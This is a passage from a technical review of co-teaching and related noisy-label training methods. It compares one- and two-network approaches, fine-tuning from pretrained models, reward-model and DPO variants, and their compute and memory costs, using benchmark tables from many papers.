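| Method | Share of selected labels that are right | Share of right labels selected |
|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 38.6% | 77.0% |
| DivideMix with XMix | 25.6% | 99.2% |

These figures imply that XMix selects almost three quarters of the dataset, about twice as much as DivideMix. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to classes whose examples DivideMix had almost all rejected. Without the extra selection step, accuracy was 82.3%. This suggests that label precision predicts performance poorly when the noise is this heavy and a selection can miss whole classes.

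*Holistic Reliability Propagation* also has two networks exchange guessed labels. It separately estimates how useful the given label and the guess are, by testing how a small training step on each would change the loss on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) still uses co-teaching and DivideMix as base methods to test its own technique.

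### Later methods without a peer

Other methods get their second opinion from something other than a second, equally trained network. *SSR* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021) uses one network in two ways. It treats a label as clean if it is the most common one among similar pictures, using the network's internal features to measure similarity. It replaces a label with the network's ordinary prediction only when that prediction has a probability above 0.8 or 0.9. With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, more than 95% of the replacement labels were right. The two judgements can fail in different ways, although both depend on the same features.

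Jo-SNC, a method by Sun, Yao and colleagues, replaces the peer network with a running average of the network's own weights. After each training step, the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the current network, so it reflects roughly the last hundred steps, or about a quarter of an epoch on CIFAR-100. This smooths out brief fluctuations, but the average doesn't stay very independent of the network and will soon repeat any mistake the network has settled into.

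Jo-SNC also treats rejected pictures in two ways. It makes two altered versions of each picture and compares the network's predictions for them. If the predictions are similar, the picture probably belongs to a class in the dataset, and the network trains on a guess that favours the five or ten most likely classes. If they differ widely, the picture may belong to none of the dataset's classes, so the network learns only that the picture is not in the least likely class. DivideMix, by contrast, has to guess a class for every rejected picture.

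In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) use a small second model to correct labels. It takes a picture's features and noisy label and outputs a corrected label for the main network. A small set of correctly labelled examples guides the training. These examples provide outside evidence that a co-teaching peer lacks, but somebody has to check their labels first.

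*SelectMix* (2025) keeps the suspect label. When a picture's label conflicts with the network's prediction, the method blends the picture with a reliable one from the predicted class and gives the blend a label that includes both classes.

### One network or two on the same benchmark

Two datasets of real web pictures allow a rough comparison: ANIMAL-10N, which has few wrong labels, and mini-WebVision, where an estimated 20% are wrong.

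| Method | Trained networks | mini-WebVision | ANIMAL-10N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Two | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| DivideMix | Two | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| *Holistic Reliability Propagation* | Two | Not reported | 84.3% |
| XMix | Two | 80.2% | 90.3% |
| Jo-SNC | One, plus its running average | 82.6% | 86.2% |

Jo-SNC leads on mini-WebVision and XMix on ANIMAL-10N, so the number of networks doesn't predict the ranking. XMix also benefits from a network trained on pictures from outside the dataset, which probably helps with animals that are easy to confuse. Both methods clearly beat DivideMix, but they differ from it in too many ways to show how much a second network helps a modern method. Measuring that would require testing a version of each method with the second network removed, and the tests in *Holistic Reliability Propagation* remove other components but not that one.

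Comparing scores across papers can't replace such a test, because even DivideMix's scores vary widely between them. On CIFAR-100N, Fan and Li list it at 55.2%, while Li, Lu and colleagues and *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) list it at 71.1%. On CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, it scores 76.0% in the original paper and 66.4% in *Holistic Reliability Propagation*. These gaps of 15.9 and 9.6 points are much larger than the 0.6 to 3.8 points that the second network added to DivideMix.

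## Does it still work when both networks start from the same pretrained weights?

Han and colleagues gave their two networks different random weights. Developers now often take a model pretrained on a very large collection of text or pictures and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Two copies of one pretrained model select the same examples at first, so swapping their selections has no effect.

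Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptRM*, argue that starting from the same pretrained weights "fundamentally undermines" the difference between the two networks that co-teaching relies on, and makes them become alike too early. They also reject random starting weights as a remedy, because these could destroy what the model learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning is also short. Yu and colleagues trained for two epochs on at most 75,000 examples in batches of 128, which is fewer than 1,200 steps. Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps. Two copies of a fine-tuned model therefore have little time to become different, but also little time to memorise individual wrong labels.

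Researchers have used two-network methods in fine-tuning anyway. *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (2023), for example, includes co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR as baselines for fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model. Two copies of a pretrained network can diverge if they train on different examples, see them in a different order or receive differently altered inputs. They can also diverge if their new output layers or adapters start with different random values. A pair can also combine two different architectures.

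### Six models with different amounts of ambiguity

Yu and colleagues make their models differ by changing the training data. Their task is to block a language model's poor comments on code changes. Programmers at a large internet company could accept, reject or ignore each comment. The ignored comments are ambiguous, because a busy programmer may skip a good one. The method has four steps.

1. The program builds six training sets, each with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The negative examples are rejected comments. The positive examples are accepted comments, mixed with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% ignored ones.
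2. It fine-tunes one copy of a 30-billion-weight language model on each set.
3. It tries combinations of these models on 100 comments labelled by experienced engineers. A combination blocks a comment either by majority vote or only if all its models agree. The program picks the combination that blocks the most poor comments for each good one, provided it blocks at least 40% of the poor ones.
4. The chosen combination relabels all the comments, and the program trains a final model on the new labels.

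A model that has learned to treat many ignored comments as good blocks comments less readily. The table shows the results on 1,000 comments from the company and 1,000 from public GitHub projects.

| Model | Company: poor blocked | Company: good blocked | GitHub: poor blocked | GitHub: good blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.0% | 12.8% | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the raw feedback | 73.0% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
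| ConceptRM, majority vote | 51.2% | 16.8% | 51.8% | 16.2% |
| ConceptRM, unanimous vote | 50.8% | 15.8% | 48.6% | 13.8% |

On the company's comments, the model trained on raw feedback blocked poor comments at 2.1 times the rate it blocked good ones. With the unanimous vote, ConceptRM raised this ratio to 3.2. This matters to the company because a blocked comment may have pointed out a serious fault.

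However, a model can raise this ratio by blocking less. Half of the test comments are good, so accuracy is the average of the share of poor comments blocked and the share of good comments let through. On the company's comments, accuracy is 69.1% for the model trained on raw feedback and 67.5% for ConceptRM with the unanimous vote. Training on the cleaned labels made the model block less but did not make it more accurate. To find out whether it also made the model better at telling good comments from poor ones, Yu and colleagues would have to make the raw-feedback model block at the same rate and compare the two again.

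Yu and colleagues call their method a form of co-teaching, but it lacks the defining step, in which networks pass low-loss examples to each other. The six models train separately, and the program combines their outputs only afterwards, much as DisagreeNet pools the predictions of ten networks.

The models also differ mainly in how cautious they are, which may not help them catch each other's mistakes. If each more cautious model blocks only comments that the less cautious ones also block, a unanimous vote always gives the same answer as the most cautious model alone. ConceptRM's results are therefore weak evidence on whether co-teaching works from a shared start, and Yu and colleagues didn't test ordinary co-teaching on their data.

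### Different halves of each batch

Seven years earlier, in *Learning a Matching Model with Co-teaching for Multi-turn Response Selection*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2019) had started two models from the same weights, and both improved. The models pick the best reply in a conversation from ten candidates. The researchers trained them on a million conversation-reply pairs. Half of the replies were real, and a program had chosen the others and labelled them unsuitable.

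Some of the automatically chosen replies were suitable, despite being labelled "unsuitable". In the test data from an online shop, human judges accepted an average of 2.5 of the ten candidates, although only one was labelled suitable. If the real reply is always suitable, about 17% of the "unsuitable" labels are wrong. If the "unsuitable" labels in the training data were wrong at the same rate, about 8% of all the training labels would be wrong.

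Feng and colleagues trained one model on all the data and made two copies of it. They then split every batch in half. Copy A ranked one half by loss and passed the 90% with the lowest loss to copy B, and B did the same for A with the other half. The copies therefore never trained on the same example in the same step. This can be enough to make them diverge, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch.

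The table shows precision at 1, the share of conversations in which the model's top choice was suitable. DAM and SMN are two model architectures, and Douban is a Chinese discussion site.

| Data | Model | Before co-teaching | After co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | DAM | 0.621 | 0.653 |
| Online shop | SMN | 0.598 | 0.622 |
| Douban | DAM | 0.426 | 0.442 |
| Douban | SMN | 0.396 | 0.418 |

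Feng and colleagues also tried softer exchanges, in which the peer reduces the influence of doubtful examples instead of removing them. These raised DAM to about 0.45 on Douban, and on the shop data they did about as well as selection.

Two networks that start from the same weights can still improve. But Feng and colleagues compared the co-taught models only with the model both were copied from. They didn't test a pair with two random starts, or a single model selecting its own examples. Dropping a tenth of the data might have helped a single model just as much.

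Their starting point also differs from the one that worries Yu and colleagues, because the copied model had learned from the same noisy pairs rather than from a large general collection. Both copies therefore began with the same memorised mistakes, which should have made it harder for them to correct each other.

### The same examples in a different order

In *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025), Gou, Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test with a large pretrained model. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights to answer questions about pictures, using 100,000 examples. In half of these, another model had replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one. The two co-taught models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the order of their training data.

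Gou and colleagues tested the models on eleven benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the separate scores.

| Method | All eleven tests | Three multiple-choice tests | Other eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 49.1 | 67.0 | 42.4 |
| Self-selection | 46.2 | 52.8 | 43.7 |
| Co-teaching | 48.0 | 62.9 | 42.4 |
| JoCoR | 47.0 | 62.6 | 41.2 |
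| Self-validation | 60.2 | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| Training on clean data | 61.7 | 69.8 | 58.6 |

Co-teaching beat self-selection by 1.8 points overall but did worse than no filtering. Most of the gain came from the multiple-choice tests, where self-selection had lost 14 points and the second model recovered 10. On the other eight tests, the second model didn't help.

The shared start may not be the main reason for this poor result, because loss was a weak guide to which answers were right. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the corrupted data, then used its losses to select enough examples to include a quarter of the clean ones. Fewer than 70% of the selected examples were clean, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. A language model's loss measures how predictable the words of an answer are, and a plausible wrong answer can be just as predictable as the right one.

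Self-validation worked much better. It asks the fine-tuned model whether each answer is correct and ranks the examples by its response. More than 90% of the examples selected this way were clean, and further training on them brought the model close to the result for clean data. So changing how one model judged the examples helped far more than adding a second model that judged them the same way. Self-validation didn't work for a model with half a billion weights, which was poor at judging answers.

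Two copies could also train separately for longer before they start to exchange examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues did this with image classifiers and found it more stable than tuning how quickly the keep rate falls. Longer separate training would give copies of a pretrained model more time to diverge, but also more time to memorise wrong labels.

### Two reward models

The strongest evidence for co-teaching with pretrained models comes from reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in public datasets may have the wrong answer marked.

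If r is the score, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1. The loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. A wrong label always raises the loss by the gap between the two scores, so the loss can be used to identify a wrong label when the model scores the better answer much higher, but not when it scores the answers almost equally.

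Zhang and colleagues train two reward models that pass their low-loss pairs to each other. Unlike Han and colleagues, they drop a fixed share of every batch from the start. They also sort the training data before each epoch so that pairs with a large gap between the scores come first. They expect this to keep the two models similarly skilled.

The experiment used a language model with 3 billion weights and a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with some of the labels flipped. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of whether a reward model scores the better answer higher.

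| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Self-selection | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Sorting, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Exchange, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Exchange and sorting | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Exchange without sorting, which is close to plain co-teaching, beat self-selection by 3.7 to 4.7 points. This gain is larger than most in Han and colleagues' original experiments.

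Filtering out wrong labels may not explain the whole improvement. Sorting the data without dropping any of it also beat self-selection. Adding the exchange to sorting gained 3.9 points when no labels were deliberately flipped but only 2.9 when 40% were, whereas a noise filter should help more as noise increases. The original labels may already have contained many errors, which would explain the gain without added flips but not why the gain was smaller with them.

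Zhang and colleagues also checked how well the losses separated right labels from wrong ones when 40% of the labels were flipped. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest losses, 83% had flipped labels when the losses came from a model trained with the full method, and 78% when they came from an ordinary reward model, so the full method ranks pairs only slightly better.

Two reward models built on the same language model can still start out different. Each needs a new output layer to produce a score, and that layer usually starts with random weights. The two models then score the first batch differently, even if everything else is identical. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare pairs that start with identical output layers to pairs that start with different ones, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain depends on this difference.

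They also applied the exchange to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO needs no new output layer, and both models start from the same fine-tuned weights. It scores an answer by how much more likely the answer has become since training began, so every score starts at zero. Every pair therefore starts with the same loss, 0.69, so the first selection is arbitrary. If the two models also see the same batches, only effects such as dropout or rounding can make them differ.

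The DPO version still outperformed the best competing method, winning 76.3% of comparisons with reference answers on average, against 71.6%. Zhang and colleagues counted a tie as half a win. But they report no DPO run with self-selection, so the gain could come from filtering and sorting alone.

### Different architectures

Pairing two different pretrained models avoids the shared starting point, but the results are mixed. Feng and colleagues paired DAM with SMN on the shop data. DAM scored 0.652, compared with 0.653 when paired with a copy of itself, and SMN scored 0.626, compared with 0.622 with its own copy. On Douban, using one of the softer exchanges, DAM scored 0.438 with SMN and 0.451 with its own copy. Feng and colleagues suspect that the weaker model couldn't teach the stronger one well.

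Zhang and colleagues paired models from the Llama and Qwen families with no added flips. The table gives RewardBench accuracy.

| Approximate size | Two Llama models | Two Qwen models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 77.6% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| 7 to 8 billion weights | 81.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

The mixed pair was best among the small models, by about a point, but two copies of the better model beat it among the larger ones. The quality of the peer network seems to matter at least as much as how different it is.

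Peng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Golden Teacher*, combined two models that differ much more. The models sort documents into classes when only a few of the documents have labels. One is a language model that reads the text, and the other is a graph neural network that uses both the text and the links between documents. The method is closer to Blum and Mitchell's 1998 co-training, which divided web pages in a similar way, than to co-teaching. In each round, both models guess labels for the same 1,500 unlabelled documents and pass their most confident guesses to each other.

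With three labelled papers per class on Cora, a set of 2,708 research papers, the language model reached 85.8% accuracy. The best earlier method, in which the graph network helps train the language model but doesn't learn from it, reached 77.9%. Letting both models learn was important on PubMed, a set of medical papers, where accuracy fell from 91.3% to 76.7% when Peng and colleagues stopped updating the graph network after its initial training.

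The two models' error rates also followed different patterns. On a large set of computer science papers, before the models had taught each other, the language model was wrong about half the time regardless of how many links a paper had. The graph network was wrong on about 85% of papers with a single link and about 65% of those with many. A model with such high error rates can still help train the other if it passes on only its most confident predictions. On Cora, 97% to 100% of the predictions the graph network passed on were correct.

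Peng and colleagues argue that such differences last longer than those from random initialisation. This is plausible because papers with few links will always be hard for the graph network. But they didn't test a pair of language models or a pair of graph networks, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from the difference in architecture.

### Adapters and altered inputs

Developers often fine-tune a large model through an adapter, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In the common type that Peng and colleagues use for their language model, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model's initial predictions are exactly those of the pretrained model.

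Two copies could therefore have different random adapters without losing any pretrained knowledge, which answers the objection that Yu and colleagues raise to random starts. If G is the gradient for W and η is the learning rate, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the combined weights by

−ηGAᵀA.

Two copies with different values in A change differently even if they train on the same batch. With the settings Peng and colleagues use, A has only eight rows but thousands of columns, so the two changes would be almost unrelated. But different weights don't guarantee different mistakes, and their experiment doesn't test whether the mistakes differ, because only one of its two models has an adapter. A test would require two copies of the same language model with different adapters.

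Altering the inputs differently for each copy, such as by cropping or recolouring pictures, would also leave the pretrained weights intact, but none of these fine-tuning experiments tested this. The closest evidence comes from the segmentation networks of Li, Wang and colleagues, which did better when each network received a different version of each picture.

### Keeping the random starts

A pretrained model can supply the labels instead of the starting weights. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) wanted to find cars, people and other objects in road images. A large pretrained model that links images and text drew a box around each object and named it. It made mistakes and was too slow to use in a car, so they trained two small, fast networks on its labels, each starting from different random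 weights.

One picture can contain both correctly and incorrectly annotated boxes. Ordinary co-teaching would keep or drop the whole picture, so Bhaskar and colleagues had each network select individual boxes for its peer. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and penalises false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

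| Training | KITTI | ACDC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all the automatic labels | 31.1 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Co-teaching, whole pictures | 39.4 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| Co-teaching, single boxes | 46.6 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| One network, human labels | 90.3 | 29.6 | 51.9 |

Selecting individual boxes instead of whole pictures added between four and seven points. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test a single network that selected its own boxes, and they trained the co-taught pairs for 300 epochs but the ordinary network for 200. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from the second network.

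Different random starts also can't help when the pretrained model misses an object. Neither network has a box to select or reject, so both learn from the same incomplete labels. On KITTI, replacing a tenth of the automatic labels with human ones raised the score from 46.6 to 58.0. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to objects the pretrained model had missed.

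## What does the second network cost, and can it be replaced?

Co-teaching trains two networks where ordinary training needs one. The extra computation depends partly on whether the program really skips the examples it drops.

### Counting the computation

Training on an example requires a forward pass, which computes the prediction and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so if a forward pass takes 1 unit, ordinary training takes about 3 units per example.

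Self-selection needs a forward pass on every example to rank the batch, but a backward pass only on the fraction R that it keeps, so it costs 1 + 2R. Co-teaching does the same with two networks:

cost per example = 2(1 + 2R)

With 45% noise, the keep rate settles at 0.55 and co-teaching uses 4.2 units of compute, 1.4 times as much as ordinary training. Co-teaching always uses twice as much compute as self-selection. It uses as little as ordinary training only if it drops three quarters of every batch.

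Han and colleagues describe each network as doing a backward pass only on the examples its peer selected. But their released code computes the loss on the selected examples and then runs the backward pass on the whole batch. Cleanlab's version does the same. Both therefore use 6 units of computation, twice as much as ordinary training, whatever the keep rate.

Skipping the dropped examples would also change the method slightly. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by their average and spread across the batch. A selected example's output and gradient therefore depend a little on the dropped examples.

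A simple way to save computation is to rank the whole batch, then run the selected examples through the network again and train on those. This takes 2(1 + 3R) units of computation, where R is the keep rate, or 5.3 units when R is 0.55. It uses less computation than the released code only when R is below two thirds.

### Memory, communication and testing

The network in the released code has 4.4 million weights. Training with Adam stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages, which takes 16 bytes per weight, or 71 MB per network. The program also has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. For a batch of 128 CIFAR pictures, the outputs of the nine convolutional layers alone take 314 MB.

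The released code runs both forward passes before either backward pass, so it must hold everything for both networks in memory at once. This takes at least 770 MB, compared with 385 MB for one network. Ranking the examples first and then training one network at a time would reduce the total to about 310 MB, less than ordinary training needs, because the program would store intermediate values for only one network and only 70 selected examples.

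The memory needed for weights matters more with large language models. At 16 bytes each, 8 billion weights take 128 GB, and a second copy doubles that. Two models that differ only in their adapters could share the frozen pretrained weights, so only the small adapters would be duplicated.

The two networks can run on separate processors because they exchange very little data. Each can mark its selection with one bit per example, or 16 bytes per batch. By comparison, splitting one network's batches between two processors usually means exchanging gradients for all the weights, about 18 MB per step here. Training the pair on separate processors takes little longer than training one network, although each has to wait for the other's ranking before it can update. The two-stage method of Chen, Shen and colleagues avoids this wait until the fine-tuning stage.

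After training, one network is enough to make predictions. The released code measures each network's test accuracy separately and never averages their predictions. If the published results came from this code, averaging doesn't explain co-teaching's lead over self-selection.

Using one network can lower accuracy in methods that normally average two networks' predictions. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested DivideMix both ways on label noise that depends on the individual picture. On CIFAR-10, one network scored 0.2 points lower than the averaged pair at 20% noise and 4.0 points lower at 50%. On CIFAR-100, it scored between 1.1 and 2.8 points lower.

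### Measured training times

*Learning From Alarms* (2022) gives timings from the task of detecting an irregular heartbeat in eight million pulse recordings with unreliable labels. Co-teaching and DivideMix took nearly twice as long per epoch as the paper's own method, which trains one model. This matches the unit count for a program that doesn't skip dropped examples. The filtering method of Chen, Liao and colleagues, which trains networks on different halves of the data, took more than three days.

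Using a single network doesn't always save much time. *SplitNet* (2022) compares its one-network method with DivideMix on CIFAR-10, using the same graphics processor. SplitNet took 81 seconds per epoch and DivideMix took 108, but the total times were closer, at 8.2 and 8.7 hours, because SplitNet's warm-up took almost an hour and a half, compared with about two minutes for DivideMix. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), by contrast, a method that also uses semi-supervised learning took slightly more than half as long as DivideMix.

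### Agreement within one network

The cheapest substitutes look for a second opinion in the network's own past or in small changes to it. Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, start from the idea that a memorised label is fragile. A small change to the weights should raise the loss on a wrong label that the network has memorised, but not on a clean example that fits a general pattern. Their methods therefore keep only examples that have a low loss under several versions of the network. They tested three sources of versions:

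- several separately initialised networks
- several forward passes through one network with dropout active
- one network at the current epoch and the epochs just before it, a method they call LTEC

LTEC stores the earlier selections rather than the earlier weights, so it needs no more computation than self-selection. The table shows final CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over four runs, and the methods in the last three columns each use five versions.

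| Noise | Self-selection | Co-teaching | Separate networks | Dropout passes | LTEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 84.96% | 85.46% | 86.72% | 85.42% | 88.18% |
| Symmetric 60% | 73.99% | 75.01% | 79.61% | 76.73% | 80.38% |
| Pair 20% | 85.02% | 85.24% | 86.90% | 85.44% | 88.86% |
| Pair 40% | 78.84% | 79.53% | 84.01% | 80.74% | 86.36% |

LTEC was best in every row, with half the computation of co-teaching or less. It also beat five separate networks. Useful disagreement can evidently come from a network's own changes from epoch to epoch, which can expose wrong labels, as well as from different initialisations.

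The table also weakens the case for a second network. With 40% pair noise, co-teaching beat self-selection by only 0.7 points, compared with 14.5 and 16.7 points in the two earlier experiments with 45% pair noise. This may be partly because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by three to two at 40% noise but only by eleven to nine at 45%. A second network may therefore help much only when the noise is close to the 50% limit.

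LTEC works best when it checks a moderate number of past epochs. With 40% pair noise, using three epochs gave 85.4% accuracy and using nine gave 86.6%. When an example had to be selected in every epoch since filtering began, accuracy fell to 77.3%, below that of self-selection, because one early mistake permanently excluded a clean example.

LTEC's advantage also disappeared when the wrong labels were plausible. Lee and Chung took the 40% of pictures for which trained networks' predictions were most uncertain and gave each its most likely wrong label. LTEC scored 75.5% on CIFAR-10, against 76.6% for co-teaching. These wrong labels fit a pattern, so the losses on those pictures probably stay low from one epoch to the next.

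Sun, Xing and colleagues got much worse results from a network's past predictions when they tested the main idea of SELF, a method that averages one network's predictions over epochs and rejects labels that conflict with the average. With 45% pair noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with the 56.1% they measured for self-selection. They had no code for SELF and left out its other parts, so this result may understate the full method's accuracy. LTEC still needs to be tested at 45% pair noise.

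Random weight changes can also be combined with co-teaching, though this still requires training two networks. In *Ensemble Co-Teaching for Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks under Label Noise*, Miyaji and Corrêa added noise to one network's weights and trained both networks on every example that either had selected. On MNIST with 45% pair noise, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 91.0%. They also drew the forget rate at random, so we can't attribute the gain to the weight noise alone.

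### Two heads on one network

Co-learning, by Tan and colleagues, trains one network with two outputs, called heads. Only one head learns from the noisy labels. Both use the same encoder, which turns each picture into a list of features. If one head gives two pictures similar outputs, an extra loss term pushes the other head to do the same. This discourages the head that learns from the labels from grouping pictures by their wrong labels.

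Co-learning's shared encoder halves the number of encoder weights, which saves memory, but it does not reduce computation. The encoder processes three altered versions of every picture and learns from all of them. This takes about 9 units of computation per example, compared with 6 for the released co-teaching code. Tan and colleagues write that the shared encoder greatly reduces computation, but this comparison does not support that.

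The table gives accuracy at the end of training. Food-101N is a set of food pictures from the web.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 84.8% | 90.3% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| ANIMAL-10N | 81.1% | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| Food-101N | 83.9% | 61.9% | 86.6% |

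The largest gaps probably exaggerate Co-learning's advantage. Tan and colleagues used a more modern network than Han and colleagues, yet their co-teaching score on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise was more than ten points below the original 74.0%. On Food-101N, co-teaching scored 22 points below ordinary training. Both results suggest that co-teaching's default settings didn't suit these experiments. Co-learning also blends pairs of pictures, which by itself helps against noisy labels.

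### Averages over time

A running average of the weights, like the one Jo-SNC uses instead of a peer, takes even less computation because it needs no gradients of its own. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that updating the average every 16 steps worked as well as updating it every step, so the extra computation is tiny. It also needs memory for one extra copy of the weights.

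Averaging the weights smooths out their random movement, which would otherwise require a very low learning rate late in training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues argue that keeping the rate higher makes it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. They report that the averaged network is competitive with methods designed for noisy labels. However, the averaged network eventually gets worse too, so they use a validation set to decide when to stop. In their experiments, the best point always came in the first three quarters of training, so stopping there could save computation.

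As with Jo-SNC, the average gives no protection against mistakes the network has settled into.

Other methods average predictions instead. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) describes several, including self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the given labels with a running average of the network's predictions. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, leave the labels alone and add a term to the loss, in a method called ELR:

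loss = cross-entropy + λ log(1 − Σ p_c t_c)

Here p_c is the current probability of class c, and t_c is a target based on the network's past predictions. The extra term rewards predictions that stay close to those the network made before it began to memorise.

Suppose a cat is labelled "dog", the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, and the target for "cat" is 0.9. The label pushes the score for "dog" up with a strength of 0.8, while the extra term pushes it down with a strength of 0.49λ. If λ is about 1.6, the two cancel and the wrong label has no effect. Unlike co-teaching, ELR drops no examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues object that small-loss selection favours easy examples, whose small gradients slow learning.

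*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares the methods on labels from paid workers. ELR, which uses one network, scored 83.6% on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels and 58.9% on CIFAR-100N. Co-teaching, which uses two, scored at most 1.5 points higher, with 83.8% and 60.4%. ELR+, an extended version of ELR with two networks, reached 91.1% and 66.7%, but it also trains on blended pictures, so we can't tell from these results how much the second network contributes.

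### From three networks to thirteen

Sun, Xing and colleagues used more networks instead of fewer, training up to 13 together. Each network trains on the examples that all its peers selected. Early in training, it also trains on a random share of the examples that only some peers selected, because agreement between poorly trained networks is unreliable. The table gives the accuracy of a single network from each group, averaged over five runs. The two-network column is ordinary co-teaching.

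| Dataset and noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 56.1% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 40.1% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 39.2% |

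The gains from adding networks become small after five networks under symmetric noise and after about eleven under pair noise. On CIFAR-10 with pair noise, the second network adds 16.7 points, the third adds 1.8, and each one after the eleventh adds about 0.2. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks.

Relabelling can achieve much of this gain with less computation. Sun, Xing and colleagues trained three networks for 50 epochs, used their predictions to relabel the rejected examples, and restarted the training schedule. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, the three networks then did as well as nine without relabelling.

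The same group also ran the closest thing to an equal-budget test of the exchange. They compared their method with Lee and Chung's separate-network method, using nine networks for each. In Lee and Chung's method, all nine networks train on the examples that every network selected.

| CIFAR-10 noise | Same agreed examples | Exchange between peers |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 25% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Pair 35% | 81.8% | 81.6% |
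| Pair 45% | 63.1% | 78.3% |
| Symmetric 50% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Symmetric 70% | 48.1% | 59.6% |

The exchange made a large difference under very heavy noise and almost none at lower levels. At 45% pair noise, two networks that swapped selections scored 72.8%, better than nine networks that required agreement. This is good evidence that the exchange can matter more than the number of networks, though the test is imperfect because the exchange method also includes some disputed examples early in training.

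The experiment on real data found smaller gains. The task was to predict how drugs change the activity of 978 genes in six types of human cell, from measurements of uneven quality. Co-teaching beat self-selection by 0.3 to 1.7 points on five cell types and did worse by 1.4 points on the sixth. Using three or four networks improved on co-teaching by 0.1 to 2.0 points.

### What else the same budget could buy

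The table gives the approximate compute per example for the main options at a keep rate of 0.55. Methods that require agreement may keep fewer examples and so use less compute than the first column shows.

| Method | Units if dropped examples are skipped | Units if the whole batch goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with or without a running average | 3 | 3 |
| Self-selection or LTEC | 2.1 | 3 |
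| Co-teaching | 4.2 | 6 |
| Agreement among five dropout passes | 6.1 | 7 |
| Co-learning | 9 (drops none) | 9 |
| Nine networks | 18.9 | 27 |

Instead of training a second network, a developer could train one network for twice as long or make its layers about 1.4 times wider, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. None of these studies compares either option with co-teaching using the same amount of computation. A larger network might rank examples better, but it could also memorise more wrong labels. Longer training seems less promising, since single networks often lose accuracy late in training.

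An ordinary ensemble, in which two networks are trained separately and their predictions averaged, takes as much computation to train as co-teaching without skipping. It also doubles the computation for every later prediction. Averaging did better in an indirect test by Chen, Hu and colleagues, but the data had few wrong labels. There is still no direct comparison under heavy pair noise.

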